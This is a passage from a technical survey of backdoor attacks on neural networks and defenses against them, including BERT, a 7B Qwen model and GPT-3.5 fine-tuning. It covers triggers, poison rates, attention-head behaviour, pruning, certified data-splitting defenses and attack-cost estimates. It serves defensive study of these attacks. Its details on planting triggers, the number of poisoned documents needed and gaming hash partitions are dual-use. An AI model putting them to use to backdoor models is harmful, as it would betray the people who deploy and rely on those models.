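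Zhao and colleagues found the same behaviour in BERT-base, which has 144 attention heads. They inserted the strings "cf", "bb", "ak" and "mn" into half of the negative IMDB reviews in the training set, labelled these reviews positive and trained the model on the result. They then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, as a user would. In one example, "bb" received over 90% of the attention in five of the twelve heads in the last layer. This matches the number in the example above, but heads in other layers may also have carried the backdoor.

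To compare heads without looking at individual texts, Zhao and colleagues computed how unevenly each head spreads its attention. They used the attention weights *a*ⱼ that the special position at the start of the text gives to the *n* positions in the text:

variance = Σⱼ (*a*ⱼ − 1/*n*)² ÷ (*n* − 1)

The variance is 0 if the head attends equally to every position and 1/*n* if it attends to only one. For texts of 256 positions, the maximum is about 0.0039. Averaged over 2,000 texts, the variance for one of the five heads was below 0.0005 on clean reviews and above 0.0035 on triggered ones. This head was barely selective until the trigger appeared, much like the dormant neurons in the face-recognition network.

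*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation that builds on the 2022 study, reports how much attention a backdoored BERT gave the trigger. The average was 12.5% across all heads but 89% in the top 1% of heads, compared with 4.2% and 21% in a clean model. A few heads therefore respond very strongly to the trigger, though selecting the heads with the highest values exaggerates the contrast, since it raises the average even in the clean model.

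The attacker may also be able to choose how many attention heads take part in the backdoor. Lyu trained backdoors with an extra objective that pushes randomly selected heads in every layer to attend to the trigger, and found that the number of selected heads had little effect on the attack's success.

### What happens when the drifting heads go

A head can attend to the trigger without causing the wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues therefore removed the drifting heads from their backdoored models and measured how many triggered texts the models now classified correctly. They could identify the right heads because they knew the triggers, which a defender would not. They did not fine-tune the models afterwards, and they present the test as a way to understand backdoors rather than as a defense.

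Removing every drifting head raised accuracy on triggered texts by 31 percentage points on IMDB, 23 on SST-2, 32 on Yelp reviews and 22 on Amazon reviews. The effect was real but modest, because attacks that had succeeded on at least 97% of triggered texts before pruning must still have succeeded on roughly two-thirds to four-fifths afterwards. Evidently the rest of the network contains much of the backdoor, or can produce the same behaviour once the drifting heads are gone. The dissertation reprints these figures, so it is not a second test.

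On IMDB, removing the drifting heads that normally focus on separators gained 22 points, compared with 2 points for removing those that normally focus on words such as "brilliant". Lyu and colleagues suspect the gain was larger because there were more separator heads.

Their figures show no consistent pattern of redundancy between kinds of head. If heads of one kind can replace heads of another, removing all kinds together should achieve more than the separate removals add up to. This happened on SST-2, where the separate gains add up to 17 points and the combined gain was 23, but not on Amazon, where the separate gains add up to 27 points and the combined gain was 22.

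This is discouraging for random pruning, because a random mask that removed 48 of the 96 heads would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of including all 26 drifting heads. Even a mask that included them all would correct only about a third of the triggered IMDB reviews. But a random mask also removes heads that do not drift, some of which may be essential to the backdoor, and fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor further.

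These figures are also averages over many models. A gain of 31 points could mean that pruning completely disabled the backdoor in a third of the models, or that every model answered correctly on about a third of the triggered reviews. A vote's chance of defeating the backdoor would be very different in these two cases.

### Switching off single heads

A more recent study of a larger model gives the opposite impression. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The trigger phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model begin its answer with "Aha". The researchers identified the layers whose heads mattered most for the backdoor and disabled the heads in those layers one at a time.

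They disabled a head by forcing it to pay equal attention to all the words it could see. This is milder than pruning in one respect, because the head still passes on an average of the text but can no longer select particular words. Disabling a single head this way reduced the attack success rate for the original trigger by 40% on average, and the drop was between 39.8% and 43.2% for every head they tested in the key layer.

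Lin and colleagues also added two backdoors to the same model. Disabling single heads reduced the success rate of these triggers by 38.2% to 60.2%. Both extremes come from the same added trigger, so this wider range does not describe the backdoor the researchers were trying to remove.

If removing any single head cuts the backdoor's success rate by 40%, the backdoor is close to fragile. If the losses multiply, removing two heads leaves 0.6² = 36% of the original success rate, and removing three leaves 22%. A random mask would usually remove more than two heads from a layer, so the success rate would fall well below half its original value. This is about the most favourable evidence for random pruning, but disabling heads one at a time cannot test the assumption that losses multiply. If the heads can partly replace each other, removing several might reduce the success rate by less than this.

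The narrow range of drops for the original trigger is also a little suspicious. Heads in one layer usually do different things, so one would expect some to matter much more than others. The drops might be nearly identical because disturbing any one head disrupted the whole layer. In that case, random pruning may harm the layer's normal function as much as it harms the backdoor.

A backdoor's survival rate can also change after the attacker has finished. After Lin and colleagues added their own backdoors, the layer that mattered most for the original trigger changed from layer 18 to layer 4. Disabling a single head in layer 4 then reduced the original attack's success by 94% on average. Their explanation is that the new backdoors overwrite the response to the old trigger, so that all the triggers come to depend on the same parts of the network. Their defense uses this by fine-tuning the model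 to answer normally when the added triggers appear. A defender could perhaps make an unknown backdoor more fragile in the same way before pruning at random, although that would mean deliberately planting backdoors in the model first.

### Many heads doing the same thing

In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that drifting occurs mainly with single-word triggers. When the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, the heads have no single word to focus on, so attention spreads over many words. A defense that looks for drifting heads is then less effective.

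They found a different sign that appeared with both kinds of trigger. For each pair of heads in Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, they compared how the words of the model's answer attended to the words of the prompt. They wrote each head's attention weights as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity

cos(*P*, *Q*) = (*P* · *Q*) ÷ (|*P*| |*Q*|)

which is 1 when two heads distribute their attention in the same proportions and 0 when their attention does not overlap. Triggers made the most similar heads even more alike. The similarity that only 1% of pairs exceeded rose from 0.915 on clean inputs to 0.992 on triggered ones for an attack with rare words, and from 0.885 to 0.972 for an attack with an unusual sentence structure.

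Jin and colleagues' explanation is that the trigger is the simplest clue available, so many heads rely on it and ignore the rest of the text. Heads that pick up the same clue may be able to replace each other, which would make random pruning less effective against the backdoor. But similar attention does not prove that they can, because each head derives its own vector from a word. Two heads that look at the same trigger may pass on different information, and the backdoor may need both.

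### Backdoors that outlast ordinary ability

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of what random removal does to triggered and ordinary inputs. To find poisoned images in a training set, it trains a network on the suspect data, applies dropout (switching off random neurons) while the network classifies each image, and records how often the answer changes. This resembles an ensemble with fresh masks and no fine-tuning.

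The experiments measured the shift ratio, the share of predictions that change when dropout is on. For triggered images that fool the full network, the backdoor's survival rate is one minus the shift ratio. The main tests used ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, with 10% of the training images poisoned.

At a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of predictions for clean images changed, but almost none for triggered images did. The backdoor's survival rate was therefore close to 1, even though the network had lost most of its ordinary ability. This was true both when the trigger was a visible patch and when it was a subtle warping of the whole image.

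Even worse for the defender, nearly all the clean images whose prediction changed moved to the attacker's target class. An ensemble of such networks would put almost every triggered image, and probably most clean images too, in that class, and voting would only make these mistakes more consistent.

Li and colleagues call the cause neuron bias. In their account, training on poisoned data creates strong and stable pathways toward the target class. Dropout destroys many of the details the network uses to recognise an ordinary image, and what remains favours that class. To check this, they compared the network's internal features for an image with and without the trigger. The two sets were clearly different in the intact network and almost identical under dropout.

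Dropout also pushed predictions toward one class in a network without a backdoor, but there it affected triggered and clean images alike. The stability of predictions on triggered images must therefore come from the backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of images, most clean predictions moved to a class other than the attacker's, so the shift toward the attacker's class does not hold for every dataset.

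A pruned BERT might do better for several reasons. Li and colleagues chose the dropout rate at which clean and triggered images differ most, and fewer clean predictions change at lower rates. They switched off neurons throughout an image network rather than attention heads. They also did not fine-tune the network afterward, and fine-tuning is what lets BERT keep most of its accuracy with half its heads removed. These tests cannot show whether fine-tuning weakens the backdoor as much as it restores ordinary ability.

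Li and colleagues turned the backdoor's persistence to the defender's advantage. For each image *x*, they took the probability *P*(*x*) that the full network gives to its chosen class and subtracted the mean probability of the same class over *k* runs with dropout:

uncertainty(*x*) = *P*(*x*) − (1/*k*) · Σᵢ *P*ᵢ(*x*)

A training image is suspicious if dropout hardly affects the network's confidence on it. The method measures this effect for every training image and flags those with a smaller effect than 75% of a small set of clean images. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it found an average of 99.4% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 13.6% of the clean ones. One of these attacks poisoned only 1% of the training images, and the method still found 98.2% of them, so a backdoor can survive dropout even when few images are poisoned.

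The same idea could be useful with a pruned ensemble. If random pruning leaves a backdoor working in nearly every member, the members will agree unusually well on triggered inputs, and a defender could treat unanimous, confident answers as a warning. False alarms would be a problem, because members also agree on the many ordinary inputs that are easy to classify.

### Random or targeted removal

Targeted pruning removes the most suspicious components first, so the defender needs some sign of which components carry the backdoor. Liu and colleagues used low activity on clean inputs, and Zhao and colleagues used low attention variance on clean texts. The defender can measure both without knowing the trigger.

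Jin and colleagues combine two clues in a safety score for each head:

safety = 1 − [*α* · similarity + (1 − *α*) · importance]

Similarity is the head's highest cosine similarity with any other head, and importance measures how strongly the head's output affects the model's error, relative to the most important head. The weight *α* balances the two. The method trains the heads with low scores to attend more like the safe ones, rather than deleting them, and then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. However, the clue appears only when the model processes a triggered input, so the defender has to wait until somebody uses the backdoor.

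All these methods fail if the clue that guides pruning is wrong. Heads that attend strongly both to the trigger and to words like "bad" in clean texts have high variance, so Zhao and colleagues' method prunes them late or never. Partly for this reason, the researchers consider pruning alone insufficient.

Random removal needs no clue about which heads carry the backdoor, because every head is equally likely to be removed. In the five-head example, the defender could instead rank the heads by suspicion and remove the top 43. If these include even one of the five, the removal is certain to break a fragile backdoor. If they include four and the backdoor is redundant, it survives, but it would also survive in a random ensemble. Random removal therefore has a clear advantage only when the ranking misses all the heads of a fragile backdoor. That could happen if the trigger does not produce the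 symptom the defender is looking for, or if the attacker has prepared for the ranking.

Random pruning also lowers clean accuracy more than targeted pruning of the same number of components. Liu and colleagues could remove more than two-thirds of a layer's neurons with little loss because they started with inactive ones. A random two-thirds would include about two-thirds of the neurons that the network uses on ordinary inputs. For BERT, though, random pruning at moderate rates reduces clean accuracy only slightly if fine-tuning follows.

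A defender could also combine random and targeted pruning by giving suspicious heads a higher chance of removal. As an invented example, suppose a clue flags 40 of the 144 heads, including four of the five that carry the backdoor. The defender removes each flagged head with 70% probability and each of the others with 15%, or about 44 heads per member. If the backdoor needs any three of its five heads, its survival rate falls from 84% under uniform random pruning to 31%, and its chance of winning a vote of eleven members falls from 99.7% to about 9%. This improvement depends on a fairly good clue, and a backdoor that needs only one of its five heads would still survive 96% of the time.

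## Guarantees from splitting the training data, and what they do not cover

A defender who randomly prunes copies of a suspect model cannot prove that the backdoor will be outvoted, because the defender does not know how often it survives pruning. A guarantee is possible if each member of the ensemble is instead trained on a separate part of the training data, because a poisoned example can then affect only the member trained on it. The defender can calculate a lower bound on the number of training examples an attacker would have to alter to change a given prediction. Researchers call this proved bound a certificate.

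### One model for each part of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, described what was, to their knowledge, the first certificate for individual predictions against an attacker who may insert and delete any training examples, up to a limited number. Their method, DPA, has five steps:

1. Choose a number of parts, *k*.
2. Compute a hash of each training example, a whole number that depends only on that example. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values.
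3. Divide the hash by *k* and use the remainder to assign the example to a part.
4. Train one model on each part, separately from the others.
5. Run each new input through all *k* models and output the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, output the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash is needed so that an inserted example goes into one part and every other example stays where it was. If the defender instead dealt out the examples in turn, one example inserted at the start would move all the later ones into different parts.

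Training also has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model. Neural network training normally involves random choices, such as the starting weights. Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random choices. They gave each member a different seed, which made the members' outputs less alike.

### The certificate and its proof

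Suppose that the winning class gets *A* votes on some input and a rival class gets *B*. Let *t* be 1 if a tie between the two would go to the rival, and 0 if it would go to the winner. DPA then certifies

*r* = ⌊(*A* − *B* − *t*) ÷ 2⌋

insertions and deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the defender does this calculation for every rival and uses the smallest result.

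The guarantee holds because inserting or deleting one example changes only one part of the training data, so the models trained on the other parts cast the same votes as before. At worst, the affected model switches its vote from the winning class to the rival, which shrinks the gap between them by two. After *r* changes, the gap has shrunk by at most 2*r*, so the winner is either still ahead or tied and wins the tie-break.

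For example, suppose 50 members vote 34 to 16. Nine changes to the training data can at worst make the vote 25 to 25. If ties go to the original winner, DPA certifies the prediction against nine changes. If they go to the runner-up, it certifies only eight, after which the vote is still at least 26 to 24. One more change would not necessarily alter the prediction, because the proof assumes the worst case, in which a single example gives the attacker complete control of a member.

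The defender can use this result without the clean data, because it applies to any two training sets that differ by at most *r* insertions and deletions. The defender trains models on the suspect data and counts their votes. If the certificate covers nine changes and the attacker made no more than nine, models trained on the original data would have given the same answer. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in a different part. A certificate of nine therefore covers only four altered examples.

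DPA guarantees only that the answer is the one the ensemble would have given without the poisoning, so it may still be wrong. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that DPA protects against a backdoor only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The clean-model flip rate therefore limits protection here too. A certificate for an ordinary review also does not cover the same review with a trigger added. If the trigger rewrites the sentence and makes it ambiguous, even clean members may split almost evenly, and a few poisoned examples could then decide the vote.

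### Small parts and lost accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. The fourth column gives the number of insertions and deletions at which DPA still classified half the test images correctly with a certificate:

| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Changes certified | Ensemble accuracy | Average member accuracy |
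|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% |

Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates, because even a unanimous vote certifies at most *k*/2 changes. But members trained on very few examples make more mistakes, which narrows the gap between the winner and the runner-up. Digits are easy enough to classify that the combined vote of 3,000 members, each trained on about 20 images, is still accurate. On the harder CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts reduced both the accuracy and the certificate. Nine changes is also very few for a training set of 50,000 images.

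A variant of DPA shows how much of this loss comes from the shortage of data. It assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images, so the members can safely learn general visual features from all the images together, while each uses only the labels in its own part. With 50 parts, this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.2% to 90.9%. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was still 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images could withstand 392 changed labels. Sharing features from a downloaded model is not safe in the same way, because the model may contain a backdoor.

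DPA needs little extra training, since each example trains only one member. Wang and Feizi reduced training time further by making the members smaller, dividing the width of each layer by the square root of the number of members. On 1.28 million small photographs, sixteen such members took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. However, classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

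These are all image classifiers. Later researchers adapted the approach to text, as in TextGuard, a defense for text classifiers.

### Bagging and its probabilistic certificate

Bagging gives each member a random sample of the training data, so members may share examples. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that this also gives a certificate if the samples are small. Let *N* be the size of the training set and *m* the size of each sample, drawn with replacement. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a randomly drawn member votes for the winning class, and *p*₂ the probability that it votes for the runner-up. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the prediction withstands *r* altered examples as long as

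1 − (1 − *r*/*N*)*ᵐ* < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ 2

The left side is the probability that a sample contains at least one altered example. As in DPA, each affected member can at worst switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the winner stays ahead if the share of affected members is less than half the gap between their vote shares.

If each member gets 100 of 60,000 examples, and 90% of members vote for the winner and 10% for the runner-up, the prediction withstands 305 altered examples. Small samples are essential because the guarantee holds only if the chance that a member's sample includes an altered example is less than half the gap between the top two vote shares. With the full-sized samples of ordinary bagging, that chance is already 0.63 for a single altered example, while half the gap can never exceed 0.5, so even a unanimous ensemble gets no certificate. Levine and Feizi similarly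 note that if samples were half the size of the training set, as earlier research recommended for accuracy, one poisoned example would affect half the ensemble.

The probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ are defined over all possible samples, which are too many to train a model on each. Jia and colleagues instead trained 1,000 models on MNIST and used their votes to estimate a lower bound for *p*₁ and an upper bound for *p*₂, at a chosen confidence level. With each model trained on a sample of 100 images, they correctly classified and certified 91.1% of the test images against 100 altered, deleted or inserted examples. These certificates have a small chance of being wrong, unlike those from DPA.

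Random samples have a slight advantage in theory, because two poisoned examples sometimes fall into the same sample. Levine and Feizi calculated the difference for 200 changed labels among 60,000, with 50 labels per ensemble member. The changed labels would affect 15.4% of members trained on random samples, and at most 16.7% of members trained on separate parts of the data. In practice, the uncertainty from estimating the probabilities with a limited number of models outweighs this advantage.

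*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) compares published results on CIFAR-10. Against 10 poisoned examples, DPA correctly classified and certified more than 46% of test images, while defenses based on random samples managed less than 40%, with an error rate of 0.1%. Against 20, the figures were about 34% and less than 25%. The comparison is not entirely fair to the random methods, because they allow for a somewhat broader kind of attack, but their errors accumulate as a deployed system answers more queries.

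### Letting members share some data

DPA trains each member on a separate part of the data, so adding members leaves less data for each one. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes this restriction with hash bagging, which divides the same data several times with different hash functions. Suppose a defender has 60,000 examples and wants 100 members with 1,200 examples each. One hash function produces 50 parts and a second produces 50 more, so every example reaches exactly two members.

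Random sampling would also place each example in about two members on average, but by chance a few dozen examples would be in eight or more. An attacker could reach over half the ensemble by tampering with fewer than ten of these. With hash bagging, an attacker would have to delete or insert at least 26 examples to reach more than half the members.

Chen and colleagues also criticise the usual way of counting certified predictions, which lets the attacker choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test input. A real attacker poisons the data once. Suppose five members classify three inputs, each by three votes to two, and the majorities are members 1, 2 and 3, members 3, 4 and 5, and members 1, 2 and 4. One poisoned example can overturn any of the three results, so none has a certificate on its own. But no member belongs to all three majorities, so one poisoned example can overturn at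 most two results, and a collective certificate guarantees that at least one prediction will stay the same. Computing the exact number of predictions guaranteed to stay the same is very hard for a large test set, so Chen and colleagues split the inputs into small groups and add up the groups' guarantees, which gives a weaker but valid guarantee.

Finite Aggregation, proposed by Wang and colleagues, also reuses data, but for a different reason. It splits the data into *k* × *d* parts, gives each part to *d* members, and trains *k* × *d* members in total. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 4, there are 200 members, each trained on a fiftieth of the data. Each example reaches four of them, or one in 50, which is the same share as in DPA with 50 parts.

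The benefit comes from the members that already vote for the runner-up. In DPA, the defender must assume that every poisoned example affects a member that supports the winner. In Finite Aggregation, each example affects a known group of *d* members, and the attacker gains nothing by poisoning those that already support the runner-up. In the 34-to-16 vote, 68% of members support the winner. If every group were split in that proportion, each poisoned example would close the gap by 1.36 fiftieths of the vote on average instead of two, and the certificate would rise from nine changes to 13.

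Real groups differ, and the attacker may target the worst ones, so the improvement is smaller. Wang and colleagues raised the share of certified test images by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, without changing clean accuracy. To do this, they had to train *d* times as many members, each on as much data as before.

Wang and Feizi list two further variants. One holds a run-off between the leading classes, and the other divides the data by collection time, which protects against attacks that start too late or are too short.

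### How much poison any defense could tolerate

The certificates above are small, and better proofs may not make them much larger. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the best learning method needs *n* clean examples to get a particular input right, no defense with a training set of *N* examples can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to an unspecified constant factor. The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows what clean data look like and can both insert and remove examples.

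Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, but not in general. One of these tasks has *m* possible inputs whose labels are unrelated, so a model can only memorise them. To learn the label of one input, the model has to see that input, which takes on the order of *m* random examples. A training set of *N* examples contains that input about *N*/*m* times. An attacker who tampers with those few examples removes all the information about the input's label, and no defense can recover it.

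If the conjecture is true, DPA is close to the best possible defense. A defender with the most efficient learning method can give each member roughly *n* examples, which allows *N*/*n* members and a certificate of the same order. Larger certificates then require models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the members on more varied distortions of the same images. At similar accuracy, the number of poisoned examples that DPA could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

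The conjecture concerns attacks on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners? (2023)* argues that it overestimates the power of attackers who want to cause errors across all inputs, because different inputs may require different poisoned examples. A backdoor is probably closer to an attack on one input, since the same poisoned examples teach the model to respond to the trigger in many inputs.

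For text, the obvious way to learn from less data is to start from a pretrained language model. Jia and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained network significantly improved their certified accuracy on images. But using pretrained weights brings back the risk of weight poisoning.

### Why the proof does not carry over to pruned copies

The proof for DPA depends on each training example affecting only one member of the ensemble. An ensemble of pruned copies usually lacks this property.

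Suppose a defender prunes eleven copies of a model differently and fine-tunes them all on the same data. One poisoned example is then in every member's training data and could, in the worst case, turn a vote of 11 to 0 into 0 to 11. Chen and colleagues proved that the number of poisoned examples such an ensemble can be guaranteed to withstand, called its certificate, is less than the smallest number that reaches more than half the members. Here that smallest number is one, so the certificate is zero even when all the members agree. A single example would hardly ever have this effect in practice, but the proof cannot rule it out.

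Splitting the fine-tuning data solves this problem but does not prevent weight poisoning. If all members start from the same poisoned model, the DPA formula can certify the attacker's answer. For example, if 50 members all keep the backdoor and label a negative review containing "cf" as positive, the vote is 50 to 0. The formula then correctly certifies that up to 24 changes to the fine-tuning data would not alter the label, even though the label is wrong.

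The random masks do not provide a guarantee either. A defender can use them to calculate the chance of a correct vote for a given survival rate, but a proof would need an upper limit on that rate. Assuming that the backdoor uses only a few heads could provide one. For example, a defender could divide BERT-base's 144 heads into 12 groups and let each of 12 members keep a different group. A backdoor that relied entirely on three heads could then survive in at most three members, and would lose by at least nine votes to three if the others answered correctly.

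This would be a close analogue of DPA, with heads in place of training examples, but it rests on an unrealistic assumption. All members would still share the word vectors and feed-forward layers, and the results of Lyu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor may involve many more than three heads. Each member would also have lost 92% of its heads, which would probably make it noticeably less accurate.

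### Splitting the data and pruning the members

A defender could combine the two methods by training each pruned member on its own part of the data. If the starting model is clean, the ensemble keeps the DPA certificate whatever the survival rate. The proof requires only that each member depend on no training examples outside its own part, and a random mask drawn in advance depends on none.

Pruning would not make the certificate larger. The certificate depends on the vote gap, which pruning would narrow if it made the members less accurate. Pruning might still help in practice if it made members harder to poison, but this seems doubtful when members are trained after pruning, because they can learn the backdoor with their remaining heads.

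If the defender uses the whole training set to decide which neurons or heads look suspicious for targeted pruning, one poisoned example could influence every mask, and the proof would fail. The defender would have to choose each member's mask using only that member's part of the training data, or a separate dataset known to be clean. The same restriction applies to discarding inaccurate members. Requiring a fixed minimum accuracy on trusted validation data is safe, because a poisoned example can still affect only its own member.

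If the starting model may be poisoned, combining data splitting with pruning offers two separate protections. Splitting the data guarantees that a few poisoned fine-tuning examples cannot change the result. Pruning may weaken a backdoor already in the model, but this is not guaranteed. Splitting also leaves less data for fine-tuning each pruned member. Dividing the 60,570 training examples that Chapagain and colleagues used into 50 parts would leave each member about 1,200. A pruned BERT may recover much less well on a fiftieth of the data than it did in the tests by Budhraja and colleagues, who fine-tuned it on the full training data.

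### What an attack might cost

A certificate is a worst-case figure, and experiments suggest that a real attacker needs far more than one poisoned example to plant a backdoor in a model. In the largest relevant study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size.

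The number of documents an attacker needs against an ensemble depends on how the members share data. Suppose that 250 documents are enough to control a member trained on them, that an ensemble has 50 members, and that a majority of 26 decides the answer:

| Design | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|
| one model | 250 |
| 50 pruned members, all trained on the same data | 250 |
| 50 separate parts, attacker can choose the part | 6,500 |
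| 50 separate parts, attacker cannot choose the part | about 12,500 |

An attacker can reach every member with the same 250 documents if the members share training data, but needs 250 in each of 26 parts if the data is split. An attacker who knows the hash function can keep making small changes to a document until it is assigned to the right part. If the hash function is secret, the attacker has to poison enough documents for about half the parts to receive 250 by chance.

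Even 12,500 documents would be only about 0.008% of the training text for the largest model in the study. The researchers cite an estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of a large training collection by editing Wikipedia. Splitting the data would therefore make this attack harder but probably not impractical.

Splitting also makes the attack harder only if the study's main finding holds, that a backdoor needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size. If a backdoor instead required a fixed percentage of the training data, each of the 50 parts would need only a fiftieth as many poisoned documents as the full dataset. Poisoning 26 parts would then take about half as many documents as poisoning one model trained on all the data, so splitting would make the attack easier.

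It's uncertain whether the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays constant for small parts. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model into 50 parts would give 5.2 billion tokens each, only slightly less than the smallest dataset in the study. Most other datasets would produce parts far below the tested range. Models with little training data also usually train on each example many times, which may reduce the number of poisoned examples needed. With 20 MNIST images per part, a single poisoned image is 5% of a member's training data, so the worst-case assumption behind the certificate is less far-fetched.

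The study's fine-tuning experiments more closely match the situation of a user who adapts a finished model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer in German when a trigger appeared. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. If the same held for a classifier trained on 60,570 examples, an attacker would need 50 to 90 poisoned examples with shared data. With the data split into 50 separate parts, the attacker would need 1,300 to 2,340, or about 2% to 4% of the data, assuming the attacker could choose which parts the poisoned examples went into.

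This is only a rough guide, because the result depends on the training settings and the position of the poisoned examples. With 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. In similar experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, poison at the beginning of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor. The experiments also did not show that backdoors planted in pretraining survive the full process of turning a language model into an assistant. If that process removes many backdoors, attacks would be harder than these results suggest.

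For the vote of 34 to 16, DPA certifies that the result would survive any nine changes to the training data, while the estimate suggests that an attacker would need to take over ten members with 250 documents each, or 2,500 in total. But a better attack than the one in the study might need far fewer documents. The certificate covers every attack that makes at most nine changes, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

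## Randomised head pruning tested on BERT

A randomly pruned ensemble has no certificate, so a defender has to rely on experiments. The only published test on a language model appears to be the 2025 study by Chapagain and colleagues, who compared the ensemble with five other ways of pruning attention heads in a backdoored BERT. The ensemble kept its accuracy on ordinary reviews and weakened the attacks slightly, but it did worse than most of the other strategies and worse than fine-tuning the whole model at a higher learning rate.

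The study takes its setup, and apparently its baseline figures, from PURE, a head-pruning defense that Zhao and colleagues published a year earlier. PURE produces a single network and does not use voting.

### PURE, the earlier comparison

PURE has two steps. In the first, described earlier, the user prunes the heads with the most even attention on clean text until validation accuracy falls below a limit, here 85%.

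The second step is to fine-tune the pruned model with a penalty on concentrated attention:

loss = classification error + *μ* · Σₗ *λ*ₗ · Σₕ ‖*a*ₗₕ‖

Here *a*ₗₕ is the list of attention weights that head *h* in layer *l* uses for the special position at the start of the text, and ‖*a*ₗₕ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a text of 128 positions, ‖*a*ₗₕ‖ is 1 if the head attends to only one position and about 0.09 if it attends equally to all. The penalty therefore discourages heads from concentrating their attention on a single word such as "cf". The factor *λ*ₗ makes the penalty stronger in layers whose remaining heads spread their attention evenly on clean text, and *μ* sets its overall strength.

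Zhao and colleagues first tested PURE against triggers consisting of rare strings. They used three attacks: BadNets, which is ordinary data poisoning; RIPPLe, the method of Kurita and colleagues; and layerwise weight poisoning (LWP), which plants the backdoor in every layer so that it survives fine-tuning. The user always fine-tuned on SST-2, while the attacker planted the backdoor using IMDB reviews, Yelp reviews or SST-2 itself. The table gives the LFR in percent for BERT in the IMDB and SST-2 cases, averaged over five runs:

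| Attack | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning only | Pruning only | Penalty only | PURE (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | IMDB | 83.2 | 34.9 ± 35.0 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| BadNets | SST-2 | 100 | 46.5 ± 26.2 | 14.3 | 14.6 |
| RIPPLe | IMDB | 97.4 | 57.5 ± 22.3 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| RIPPLe | SST-2 | 99.95 | 25.7 ± 9.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| LWP | IMDB | 98.3 | 21.1 ± 18.8 | 83.6 | 14.6 |
| LWP | SST-2 | 100 | 97.8 ± 2.5 | 100 | 71.1 |

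A clean BERT has an LFR of 8.3% on such texts, so PURE came close to the best possible result in most of these tests. It failed against LWP when the attacker had the user's own dataset.

Pruning contributed little against BadNets and RIPPLe, where the penalty alone did about as well as the full method, but it contributed much more against LWP with IMDB data. Pruning alone was very unreliable. Against BadNets with IMDB data, its LFR was 34.91% with a standard deviation of 35.01 points, so it must have nearly removed the backdoor in some runs and left much of it in others.

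### Two triggers that rewrite the sentence

Chapagain and colleagues tested their strategies only on two attacks whose triggers are harder to notice than rare strings. Zhao and colleagues had also tried both attacks.

HiddenKiller uses a sentence structure as its trigger. The attacker runs each text through a paraphrasing program that rewrites it in a rare pattern: a subordinate clause (such as one with "when"), a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. StyleBkd uses a writing style instead, with another program rewriting the text to sound like the Bible, ideally without changing its meaning.

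To plant these backdoors, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training data for HiddenKiller and 20% for StyleBkd, with "positive" as the target class. They then fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data, as a user would. Both studies used only SST-2 for these attacks because the rewriting programs work poorly or very slowly on long reviews. The attacker therefore always had the user's dataset, which makes the attack easier.

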